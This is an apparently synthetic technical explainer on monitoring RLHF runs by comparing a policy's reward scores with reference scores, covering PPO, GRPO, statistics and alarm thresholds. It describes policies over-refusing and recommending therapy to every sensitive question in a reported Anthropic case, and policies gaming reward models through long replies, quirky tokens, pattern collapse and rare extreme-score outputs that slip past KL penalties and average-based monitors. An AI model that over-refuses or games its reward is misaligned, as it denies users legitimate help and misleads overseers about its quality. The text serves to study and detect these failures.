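# Detecting instability in RLHF by monitoring reward scores

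## Reward models, policy training and the score being monitored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. The reward model gives any prompt and reply a single number, the reward score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its replies score higher.

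The reward model approximates human judgement by learning from people's comparisons of a limited set of replies. The policy keeps changing during training, so its replies can drift away from that set. One way to monitor this is to compare the scores of the policy's replies with reference scores, which the same reward model gives to replies from its own training distribution. A difference between the two score distributions is called a score shift, and it is a sign that the policy may be maximising a score that no longer reflects what people prefer.

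*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey since revised to cover work from 2026, describes a pipeline of three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies that people wrote. A frozen copy of the result becomes the reference model. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates several replies to each prompt (typically between four and nine), annotators rank them, and engineers split each ranking into pairs to train the reward model. The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the policy starts out identical to the fine-tuned model and then moves away from it. This order matters for monitoring because the replies that the annotators ranked came from the fine-tuned model, not from the policy as it changes during reinforcement learning.

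### From comparisons to a score

The step from comparisons to a number rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an online course on RLHF, starts from the assumption that every item has a positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as exp(r) allows the score r to be any real number, which is what a neural network naturally outputs. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives

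P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 2.0 and reply B a score of 0.5. Then exp(0.5 − 2.0) is about 0.22, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.22), or about 82%. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked A, the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator picked B, it is about 1.70, and the update pushes B's score up and A's score down. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would have given the same probability and loss because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a raw score has no fixed zero.

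The reward model is usually a language model with a linear layer on top that outputs one number at the reply's last token. Lambert notes that practitioners typically train it for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

A reward model makes errors even on replies like those that people compared. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, examined the held-out pairs on which their Chinese reward model's scores conflicted most with the annotators' choices. In each pair, the model gave the higher score to a notably longer reply, even though the longer replies tended to contain invented facts. The model's accuracy on held-out pairs was also a poor guide to its usefulness. It was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, yet a policy run that started from the 200-step version gave poor results.

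### One step of PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has been the dominant algorithm for the last stage of RLHF. It needs four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which predicts future reward. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 4* that their weights alone take up about 56 gigabytes when each model has seven billion parameters.

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The policy generates a reply to each prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward model gives each finished reply one score.

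The algorithm then subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For each token in the reply, it takes the log probability that the policy gave the token and subtracts the log probability that the reference model gives it. The sum of these differences over a reply, averaged over many replies, estimates the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. Each token receives a reward of −β times its difference, where β is a small coefficient, and the reward score is added to the last token's reward.

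For example, a three-token reply might have a score of 2.0 and log-probability differences of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the rewards for the three tokens are −0.02, −0.10 and 2.0 − 0.04 = 1.96, which add up to 1.84.

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling too early on a single way of replying, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of replies the reward model was trained on. By keeping the output close to those replies, the penalty is meant to prevent the same drift that a comparison of scores is meant to detect.

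Next, training uses the critic's predictions to turn rewards into advantages, which measure how much better things went than expected. Suppose the critic predicted remaining rewards of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 before the three tokens. The actual remaining rewards were 1.84, 1.86 and 1.96, so the advantages are 0.34, 0.26 and 0.26, and the update will make all three tokens more likely. Negative advantages would have made them less likely. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which mixes the observed rewards with the critic's later predictions. A setting λ controls the mix. At λ = 1 the calculation is the subtraction above, and lower values reduce noise but rely more on the critic's accuracy. Lambert gives 0.95 as typical. The critic trains alongside the policy, on the gap between its predictions and the returns. If its first estimates are bad, early training can be erratic even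 with a sound reward model.

Before the update, most implementations normalise the advantages to mean zero and variance one by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. Without this, a batch whose rewards all happen to be high or low can produce an outsized update.

The update itself compares the policy with the version of it that generated the batch. For each token, let ρ be the new probability divided by the old one, and A the advantage. PPO maximises

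min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is usually 0.1 to 0.2. With ε = 0.2, a token that had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 0.12. The algorithm may go over the same batch several times (two to six, in Lambert's table of common settings), then it discards the batch and samples a new one.

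Clipping discourages large moves away from the policy that generated the current batch, whereas the KL penalty discourages moves away from the reference model, which stays fixed throughout. Because clipping uses a new starting policy for each batch, many small steps that it allows can add up to a policy that is far from the reference model.

### A group average in place of the critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. For each prompt the policy generates a group of replies, and the advantage of a reply is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the reply gets that advantage. If four replies to one prompt score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2, the standard deviation is about 0.71, and the advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss, so its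 advantages come from the scores alone.

Replies that score 11, 12, 12 and 13 have the same advantages as replies that score 1, 2, 2 and 3. Normalisation has the same effect in PPO, at the level of the batch. So a policy whose scores have climbed ten points above anything in the reward model's training data still receives updates of ordinary size, and the advantages don't reflect the climb. Dividing by the standard deviation also inflates trivial differences, so scores of 2.00 and 2.01 would yield advantages about as large as scores of 1 and 3. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model from 2025, left out the division to avoid amplifying advantages on questions that were too easy or too hard.

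### Which "reward" to monitor

Training logs often have a panel with a name like "mean reward", and at least three different quantities can sit behind it.

The raw score is the reward model's unadjusted output for a reply. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source training library, lists the average raw score over a batch as "objective/scores". It lists the score after the KL penalty separately, as "objective/rlhf_reward", and has another entry for the penalty itself.

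These curves can show different trends. Suppose that over some stretch of training the average raw score rises from 2.0 to 3.0 while the KL divergence rises from 5 to 25, with β = 0.05. The penalty grows from 0.25 to 1.25, so the score after the penalty is 1.75 at both the start and the end. Someone who watched only the penalized score would miss both the rise in raw score and how far the policy had moved from the reference model.

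The remaining quantity is the score after scaling or clipping. Zheng and colleagues, for example, subtracted a mean from each score, divided by a standard deviation, and clipped the result at a limit on either side. In one run the limit was 0.3. If the mean and standard deviation were both 1, raw scores of 2 and 9 would both become 0.3. Clipping may help steady the training, but it removes the extreme values that a monitor should detect.

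Monitoring should use the raw score for each reply, saved before the penalty and any scaling are applied. The reference scores must also be raw outputs of the same reward model, or the two sets of scores won't be comparable.

### Two meanings of instability

"Unstable" can refer to either of two failures in an RLHF run, and the raw score behaves in opposite ways in them.

In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while human-judged quality stalls or falls. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy scores better on new prompts too, but the score measures quality imperfectly. Lambert's examples include long, confident replies that are no more helpful than before, and rare tokens that a policy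 repeats because a quirk of the reward model raises their score.

In training collapse, the score itself breaks down, often suddenly, and the replies become broken or empty. One cause is too large an update, which Wang and colleagues explain can invalidate the advantage estimates and destroy abilities the model gained in pretraining. The damaged policy then generates the next batch of replies, which makes it harder for the algorithm to recover. Collapse is still a practical problem in 2026. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports that in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, instability grew once a task ran past ten turns and was absent below five.

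Zheng and colleagues use "pattern collapse" to mean a form of over-optimisation in which the policy settles on a few fixed ways of replying that score highly. In their runs, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward scores rose, but human and GPT-4 evaluations showed no matching improvement.

Lambert lists a steady upward trend in mean reward as a healthy sign in a training log, and spikes, oscillation or a plateau as unhealthy signs. This rule is reasonable for detecting training collapse, but it easily misses over-optimisation, which also produces a steady upward trend. The reference scores give an idea of how high a score can go before the reward model has no evidence to support it, which the trend does not.

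### Where learned reward models are still in use

For mathematics and programming, many developers have replaced the learned reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Wang and colleagues trace this change through several models from 2025. DeepSeek-R1's developers trained its reasoning with rule-based rewards only, because they expected the policy to exploit a neural reward model. They brought back learned preference rewards in the final stage, for helpfulness and safety. Qwen 3's developers also used checked answers for reasoning, then combined rules with model-based scoring in a general stage. Mistral used mathematical software and compilers to check the correctness of Magistral's answers, and also checked their format and language.

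These recipes still use learned reward models for tasks that no program can check. Lambert considers program-checked rewards much less prone to over-optimisation, and some 2026 recipes for agents, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped the KL penalty to a reference model.

A program-checked reward has no training distribution, so there are no reference scores to compare it with. If the share of correct answers rises from 40% to 70%, the new figure can't be outside the range seen in training, because the reward wasn't trained on human comparisons. Comparing scores makes sense only for the learned part of the reward. When a run adds the two kinds together, engineers have to log the learned score separately before adding them.

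## Comparing the policy's scores with the reward model's training scores

A reward score of 3.0 is hard to interpret without the scores of the replies that people compared. If most of those replies scored between −1 and 3, a policy that averages 3.0 is at the top of the range the reward model learned from. Scores beyond that range are less trustworthy, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's replies would not fix this.

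Most of the work in comparing the policy's scores with reference scores is ruling out causes of a difference other than the policy.

### Taking the measurement

The first step is to freeze one checkpoint of the reward model, normally the one that supplies the reward during training, and use it for every score. The comparison isn't valid if some scores come from a later checkpoint, even one from the same reward model run. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that a reward model's scores inflate as its training continues. The scores jumped around the end of a pass through the data, for instance at 5,000 and 10,000 steps. The training loss fell, but the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies stayed about the same, so the model had become no better at telling them apart. If the reference scores came from step 4,000 and the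 policy's scores from step 10,000, the policy's scores would be shifted upward even if the policy had not changed.

The next step is to score both the chosen and the rejected replies in held-out comparisons, which are pairs that annotators judged but the reward model never trained on. Held-out pairs are better than training pairs because the reward model can partly memorise the pairs it trained on. In Wang, Zheng and colleagues' runs, the reward model kept improving on training pairs after the first pass through the data, but its performance on held-out pairs stalled or slipped. Memorised pairs may get more extreme scores than fresh replies, which would make the reference range too wide, and a range that is too wide can hide a real shift.

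The held-out comparisons also supply the prompts for monitoring. At regular intervals, say every 50 or 100 training steps, the policy replies to these prompts and the frozen reward model scores the replies. The sampling temperature, length limit and prompt format should stay fixed, because changing any of them can move the scores. Hardware is a smaller worry. In *Poolwise*, a paper on using reward scores to select training data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) rescored replies with three reward models on a different type of GPU and at higher numerical precision. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or better.

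Finally, each prompt needs a category, such as coding, creative writing or requests for dangerous information, and every comparison should be made within each category as well as overall. A policy's scores can leave the reference range in one category while staying well inside it in another.

### Choosing the reference replies

Engineers can compute the reference scores on the replies that annotators chose, on all the replies they compared, or on the initial policy's replies. The choice affects how to interpret a shift in the policy's scores.

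A reference made only of the replies that annotators chose will have somewhat higher scores than one that also includes rejected replies, but it doesn't isolate the good replies, because "chosen" is a noisy label. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same public comparisons from Anthropic, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the gap between the chosen and rejected scores across the ten. For about a quarter of the training pairs the average gap was negative, which means the models tended to score the rejected reply higher. The scores of chosen and rejected replies also overlapped heavily in the group's best checkpoint.

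The full set of compared replies is a better reference for checking whether the policy has left the range where the reward model has evidence. A reward model learns from comparisons, so the score it gives a single reply is an implicit comparison with the other replies in its training data. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the best-fitting reward model depends on the policy that generated those replies, even with unlimited data. If so, a score of 3.0 is a position relative to those replies, which makes their scores the natural comparison.

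The policy's scores can differ from this reference before reinforcement learning begins. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected almost all of their comparisons at Anthropic from models with 52 billion parameters. They note that replies from much smaller models tended to fall outside the reward model's training distribution. A small policy trained with that reward model could therefore show a score shift at step zero, which is worth knowing about but isn't caused by reinforcement learning.

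Comparing the policy's scores with the initial policy's scores isolates what reinforcement learning has changed. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, made this comparison using reward models they had trained to resist manipulated text. Before reinforcement learning, they ran the initial policy on all the training prompts and estimated the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores. They used those two numbers to normalise the rewards during training, so that curves from different reward models could share one chart. A value of 2 on such a chart means two standard deviations above the initial policy's average.

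This reference needs no annotated data, and it pairs every policy reply with another reply to the same prompt. But the shift at the start is always zero, so this comparison can't show whether the policy began outside the reward model's range. A later rise of two standard deviations also doesn't show whether the policy has left that range.

The reward model's scores on held-out comparisons and on the initial policy's replies are nearly the same when the annotated replies came from the fine-tuned model that becomes the initial policy. They differ when the comparisons come from a public dataset or a mixture of models, which is common in open projects, and then both are worth keeping as references. The held-out comparisons show the upper end of the range of scores on data like the reward model's training data, and the initial policy's replies provide a baseline for measuring how much the score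 has changed on each prompt.

### Why raw scores mislead across prompts

Raw scores have no fixed zero, and the zero can even differ from one prompt to the next. Take a reward model r and add to all its scores for a prompt x some number c(x), which can be different for every prompt but is the same for every reply to that prompt. For replies A and B, the new difference is

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

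The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores therefore changes neither the predicted preference nor the loss, so the training objective doesn't give different prompts a common zero point. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this objective with regression on absolute ratings, which gives each score its own target.

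Suppose a reward model's scores average 4 for replies to coding prompts and 0 for replies to poetry prompts, only because c(x) happens to be 4 higher for coding prompts. A reference sample with equal numbers of each has a mean of 2.0. A policy batch with 80% coding prompts has a mean of 3.2, even if the policy is unchanged.

Using the same prompts for both sets of scores removes this error from the mean, but not from the upper tail. Suppose the scores for each kind of prompt have a standard deviation of 1. The 99th percentile of the pooled reference is then about 6.05, and nearly every score above it belongs to a coding reply. If the policy finds a trick that raises all its poem scores by four standard deviations, the pooled share above 6.05 rises only from 1% to 2%, because the poems now score about as high as the coding replies already did.

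Paired differences avoid this. Subtracting the score of a reference reply from the policy's score on the same prompt cancels c(x). In the example, the differences would average 4 for poems and 0 for coding. A single reference reply adds noise, since two scores with a standard deviation of 1 have a difference with a standard deviation of about 1.41. Subtracting the average score of four reference replies lowers this to about 1.12. GRPO removes c(x) from the advantages in much the same way, by subtracting the group average, but the raw scores in the training log still contain it.

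Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results suggest that c(x) is more than noise. They took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset with four replies per prompt, each rated by people for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six open reward models scored the replies, and for each model the researchers kept the top 30% across all prompts. The kept replies had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then adjusted each score by subtracting the average score of twelve reference replies to the same prompt, and selected again. The average rating of the kept replies fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

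The subtraction can't change the order of replies to any one prompt, so the drop must come from discarding real information about which prompts had better replies. The two largest drops were in reward models trained on comparisons alone. These models apparently learn something sensible about prompts even though their training loss doesn't determine c(x).

That is a good argument against subtracting a reference when choosing training data. It matters less for monitoring, which compares the policy's current scores on a prompt with its earlier scores on the same prompt, regardless of whether that prompt deserves high scores in general. But monitoring also depends on the choice of reference replies. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used only the six reference replies from a Qwen model, instead of all twelve from Qwen and Llama models, selected helpfulness fell by a further 0.03 to 0.09 points.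 The reference replies for monitoring should therefore stay the same throughout a run and across any runs that engineers want to compare.

A quick check is to calculate the share of score variance that lies between prompts rather than among replies to the same prompt. In the coding-and-poems example, this share is 80%, because the variance between the two kinds of prompt is 4 and the variance within each is 1. If the share is close to zero, pooled and paired comparisons will give similar results.

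### Statistics for the comparison

Four statistics cover most of what a monitor needs:

- Mean shift is the policy's mean score minus the reference mean, divided by the reference standard deviation.
- Tail share is the fraction of policy replies that score above the 99th percentile of the reference scores. Without any shift it is about 1%.
- Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares the two distributions at every score. For each possible score, take the fraction of each sample at or below it. The distance is the largest gap between the two fractions, and it runs from 0 for identical samples to 1 for samples that don't overlap.
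- Spread within a prompt is the standard deviation of the scores of several replies to one prompt, averaged over prompts.

In an invented example, the reference scores are normally distributed with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1.0, so their 99th percentile is about 3.53. In one policy batch, all the scores have risen and are normally distributed with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.8. In another batch, the scores of 95% of the replies follow the reference distribution, and the remaining 5% of replies all score 8.

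| | Reference | General rise | A few extreme scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.54 |
| Mean shift | 0 | 1.8 | 0.34 |
| Share above 3.53 | 1% | about 25% | about 6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0 | about 0.69 | about 0.05 |

All the statistics pick up the general rise, but the batch with a few extreme scores is harder to catch. Its mean shift of 0.34 looks like ordinary progress early in a run. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would also miss it, because with 1,000 scores in each sample, the test requires a distance of about 0.06 at the 5% level, and this batch's distance is smaller. But the tail share is six times its normal value. Among 1,000 replies, about 60 would score above the line, compared with the 10, give or take 3, expected by chance. A long upper tail like this can be a sign of pattern collapse.

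A reliable estimate of the tail share requires a large reference sample. With 1,000 reference scores, only ten are above the 99th percentile, so the true share of reference-like replies above the estimated line could easily be anything from 0.5% to 1.7%. Several thousand scores are better. For small categories, the 95th percentile is a more stable line.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to a specially designed reward model. It measures how far each policy reply lies from the initial model's replies in the reward model's internal representation, and uses outliers to detect replies that exploit the reward. Replies that GPT-4 flagged as exploiting the reward were consistently outliers. Standard reward models did not show this pattern, so the method can't simply be added to an existing run that uses one.

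Measuring the spread of scores within a prompt requires several replies to each prompt, because the distributions in the table don't determine it. This spread is useful because c(x) doesn't affect it and because it can change while the mean looks normal. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that as PPO changed the policy, their reward model distinguished less clearly between different replies to the same prompt. A shrinking spread can therefore mean that the reward model has lost its ability to tell replies apart, or that the policy has started to write nearly the same reply every time. Reading a handful of replies is usually enough to determine which explanation is correct.

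### Over-cautious replies at Anthropic

Bai and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to help explain a failure in training a policy to be both helpful and harmless. Their preference data came in two sets. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for help with text-based tasks and picked the better reply. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful one.

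Early in the project, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated replies to every remotely sensitive question. For instance, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues plotted the reward model's scores for the helpfulness and harmlessness comparison data separately. Next to these, they plotted the scores of a 52-billion-parameter policy on held-out prompts of each kind during training. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the harmlessness data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the range of the helpfulness data. They concluded that the policy was over-optimised for harmlessness and probably still under-optimised for helpfulness.

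They explain that refusing takes less skill than being helpful. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, so the policy only has to learn to recognise harmful requests. Their data collection made the imbalance worse, because crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply at each turn and the conversations became more harmful as they went on. The comparisons covered what a model should not do, but beyond the first turn the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request would look like, such as one that explains what is wrong with the request and tries to talk the person out of it.

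If the reference set is full of poor replies, the upper tail of its scores starts low, so a plain refusal can land there on the plot without exploiting the reward model in any unusual way. The position in the tail was still informative, because the training data provided little evidence in that range for distinguishing a blunt refusal from a thoughtful one.

Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning partly solved the problem, though traces of the old behaviour remained in later samples. More harmlessness data of the same kind would not have solved it, because if refusing already counts as the least harmful reply, it is easy to learn and hard to improve on. Bai and colleagues hoped to collect new harmlessness data in which crowdworkers would pick the best reply.

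This case is limited evidence for monitoring because the researchers had already noticed the problem in the replies and used the scores only to diagnose it. They also compared just one policy with its reference data, by eye, so the case doesn't show how often scores reach the upper tail without harm. But it is a strong argument for splitting the scores by category. In a pooled average, normal helpfulness scores would have diluted the shift in harmlessness scores, and the overall curve could have looked fine.

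### Setting an alarm when scores are meant to rise

Reinforcement learning is supposed to raise scores, so a test for any difference will flag every successful run. With 1,000 replies in each sample, the standard error of the mean shift is about 0.045, so a shift of 0.1 is statistically significant. The threshold has to depend on how large a shift is acceptable, which a significance test can't determine.

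To estimate how much the statistics vary by chance, engineers can repeatedly split the reference scores into random halves and compute every statistic between the halves. The alarm threshold for each statistic should be well above these values. A jagged reward curve is a poor reason to raise an alarm. In *S2T-RLHF* (2026), methods that assign credit to individual tokens had larger short-term fluctuations in reward than a smoother alternative, but the differences between the curves did not necessarily lead to large gaps in the final preference results. Requiring two or three consecutive readings above the threshold filters out most of this noise.

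Developers can also allow for the rise in reward score that training should produce. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training, the gain in reward score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. If the score has gained 0.5 by the time the divergence is 4, this pattern predicts a gain of 1.0 at a divergence of 16 and 1.5 at 36. A gain well above the predicted one would be a reason to look at the policy's replies. Bai and colleagues only hoped that this sort of predictability might help to detect unexpected behaviour, and a policy whose score follows the pattern isn't necessarily safe.

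The best way to choose the level is to find where the reward model stopped being accurate in an earlier run. Bai and colleagues describe a rigorous way to do this, in which crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different points in training. Because that is slow and expensive, they also tried a cheaper method. They split their comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, used one of the models to train the policy, and scored the policy with both. The two scores agreed closely at first. After about 150,000 training samples they diverged, and the reward model used in training gave the higher score.

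The score shift at which the two reward models diverge is a reasonable threshold for later runs with similar data. Suppose they diverged when 15% of the policy's replies scored above the reference 99th percentile. The general rise in the invented example, with 25% above that percentile, would then exceed the threshold, while a run at 10% could continue. This threshold is likely to be too high, because both reward models were trained on the same kind of data and can share the same mistakes. If they do, their scores will still match after people would no longer agree with them. It is therefore safer to set the alarm somewhat below the point of divergence.

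An alarm also needs testing on healthy runs. *EvalStop* (2026), on stopping RLHF runs early on shared computing platforms, describes a simple rule that stopped every RLHF run in its test. The rule still had a precision of 57%, meaning that 57% of the runs it stopped were exploiting their reward, because the test was set up so that about 60% of the RLHF runs were doing so.

Even with a good alarm, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how often runs fail. If an alarm goes off in 90% of failing runs and 10% of healthy ones, about 93% of its alarms are correct when 60% of runs fail, but only about 32% are correct when 5% fail. A team whose runs rarely fail should therefore respond to an alarm with a quick check, such as reading the policy's replies, before stopping the run.

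How often the scores are checked also matters. The *EvalStop* experiments evaluated the model every 15% of a run by default, and lengthening the interval to 30% delayed detection so much that early stopping saved less than 1% of the run's time. Those were separate evaluations of the model, which take up GPU time. Scoring a few hundred extra replies with a reward model that is already in memory takes much less, so score checks can be far more frequent.

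When an alarm goes off, the monitor should save the replies that caused it, along with their prompts and categories. Distribution statistics measure the size of a change but not its direction. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes this criticism of KL divergence, and it applies equally to a score shift, which can come from better replies or from a new trick. Someone has to compare the replies above the line with the initial policy's replies to the same prompts, and look for anything the high-scoring replies have in common, such as a recommendation to see a therapist.

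## Why scores beyond the training range are unreliable

An alarm that triggers when scores leave the reference range is useful only if scores outside that range are less reliable than scores inside it. As the policy drifts away from the replies the reward model was trained on, that training data does little to limit the reward model's errors on new replies. Training the policy also favours replies that the reward model overrates, because it makes high-scoring replies more common.

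### A good fit for the wrong replies

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the problem as covariate shift, in which a model's inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. In RLHF, the policy's replies change during training, but people's preferences do not.

Let θ° be the reward model parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs of replies from the initial policy, and θ* the parameters with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the current policy. If L is the loss on the current policy's replies, then

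L(θ°) ≥ L(θ*)

because θ* is by definition the best choice for those replies. The two sides are generally equal only at the first update, when the current policy is still the initial one. More comparisons of the initial policy's replies bring the reward model closer to θ°, not to θ*. Standard RLHF is therefore inconsistent in the statistical sense: it may not reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited training.

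For example, suppose the quality of a reply is 4x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words. The reward model can only fit a straight line, and nearly all the replies in its training data are about 100 words long. The curve has a slope of 2 at x = 1, so the best line is close to 1 + 2x.

| Length of reply | Quality | Reward score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 words | 3 | 3 |
| 200 words | 4 | 5 |
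| 300 words | 3 | 7 |
| 400 words | 0 | 9 |

A million more comparisons of 100-word replies would give the same line, but comparisons of 300-word replies would give one that slopes downward, which is correct for a policy that writes at that length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses length to illustrate this failure, and mentions trained policies that wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

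The inconsistency arises because the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, which the covariate-shift analysis assumes is generally true. A reward model that could represent them would in principle learn them for every reply from unlimited data, because a language model gives every possible reply a probability above zero. Real datasets are far too small for that. A set of 100,000 comparisons has 200,000 replies, so if the initial policy writes a certain kind of reply once in a million attempts, there is about an 82% chance that the dataset has no example of it.

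Reinforcement learning can make such replies common. At a KL divergence of 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms), a typical reply from the trained policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as it was under the initial policy.

The covariate-shift paper illustrates the argument with a problem small enough to plot. The policy picks points on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units. Accuracy is the share of pairs, drawn from the current policy, that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. It starts high and drops quickly as the policy moves, while the true reward improves at first and then gets worse. Such a small network can hardly fit the whole surface, so the experiment doesn't show how severe the problem is for a large reward model. Accuracy on the current policy's outputs is still the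 right thing to measure, because policy updates depend on how the reward model ranks those outputs. A real run has no true reward to check that ranking against, so a shift in reward scores serves as an easily computed substitute.

### How selection favours overrated replies

Errors on unfamiliar replies would do less harm if they averaged out, but selecting replies by their score prevents this.

Suppose each reply's score is its quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone generates 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of 3.55. On average, quality and error each contribute 1.77 of this. The errors of all 100 replies average about zero, but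 a reply with a large positive error is more likely to have the highest score.

Gao and colleagues give the general formula:

real share of the gain = Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error and the quality have equal variance, half of any selected gain is real. If the error has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% is real, and if it has four times the variance, only 20% is. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

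In this simple model, the score exaggerates progress, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. In practice, quality sometimes falls as the score rises, and one more assumption is enough to reproduce this. Suppose 10% of the replies are of a kind that the reward model hasn't seen. Familiar and unfamiliar replies have the same average quality, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the error's standard deviation is 0.5 for familiar replies and 2 for unfamiliar ones. The table shows the effect of keeping only the replies above a certain score.

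| Keep scores above | Unfamiliar replies among those kept | Average quality of those kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 1.16 |
| 2 | 36% | 1.49 |
| 3 | 73% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 96% | 1.08 |

Past a threshold of about 2, stricter selection lowers the average quality, even though the errors average zero in both groups. The highest scores come mostly from the replies that the reward model judges worst. (At thresholds well above 4, the average would slowly rise again, because even the scores of unfamiliar replies contain some information.)

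### Heavy-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors are almost never extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what changes when errors are heavy-tailed, which makes extreme errors more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0.

They prove that if the initial policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target there is a policy whose average score exceeds the target while its KL divergence from the initial policy is as close to zero as one likes. The policy does this by replying almost exactly as before, except that it very occasionally gives a reply with an enormous score. Suppose it gives a reply that scores at least t with probability 1/t. This raises the average score by at least about 1. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare such replies were under the initial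 policy:

| t | How often the policy uses it | KL cost if scores above t had probability 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if they had probability e^(−t) (light tail) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

If reward scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score by occasionally producing outputs with extreme scores. The more extreme those scores are, the less the policy has to diverge from the original model to reach a given average, so a KL penalty does little to prevent this. If the extreme scores are due to error, average quality stays about where it was before training. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

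Rare extreme scores would be hard to detect from the bulk of the scores. In the bottom row, the share of replies above the reference 99th percentile would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%, and a sample of 500 replies would contain no extreme score about 60% of the time. Logging the highest score in every training batch, not just in the monitoring sample, makes extreme scores easier to catch.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimizing the score still raises average quality. The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(score/β) and then rescales. When the score is quality plus error, this factor equals exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β). Because the errors are independent of quality, average quality rises exactly as much as it would at the same β without error, though the policy moves further from the initial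 one. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Independence is the weak point of this result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with standard deviation 1. The score is exactly right for replies with quality below −1 or above 1, and has a normal error with standard deviation 2 for the mediocre replies in between. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet a score of 10 almost never comes from a reply with quality 10, which would be ten standard deviations from the mean. It comes from a mediocre reply with an error of about 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations out. However strict the selection, the expected quality of the selected replies stays below 1. (The paper puts its limit at 0, but it works out at 1.)

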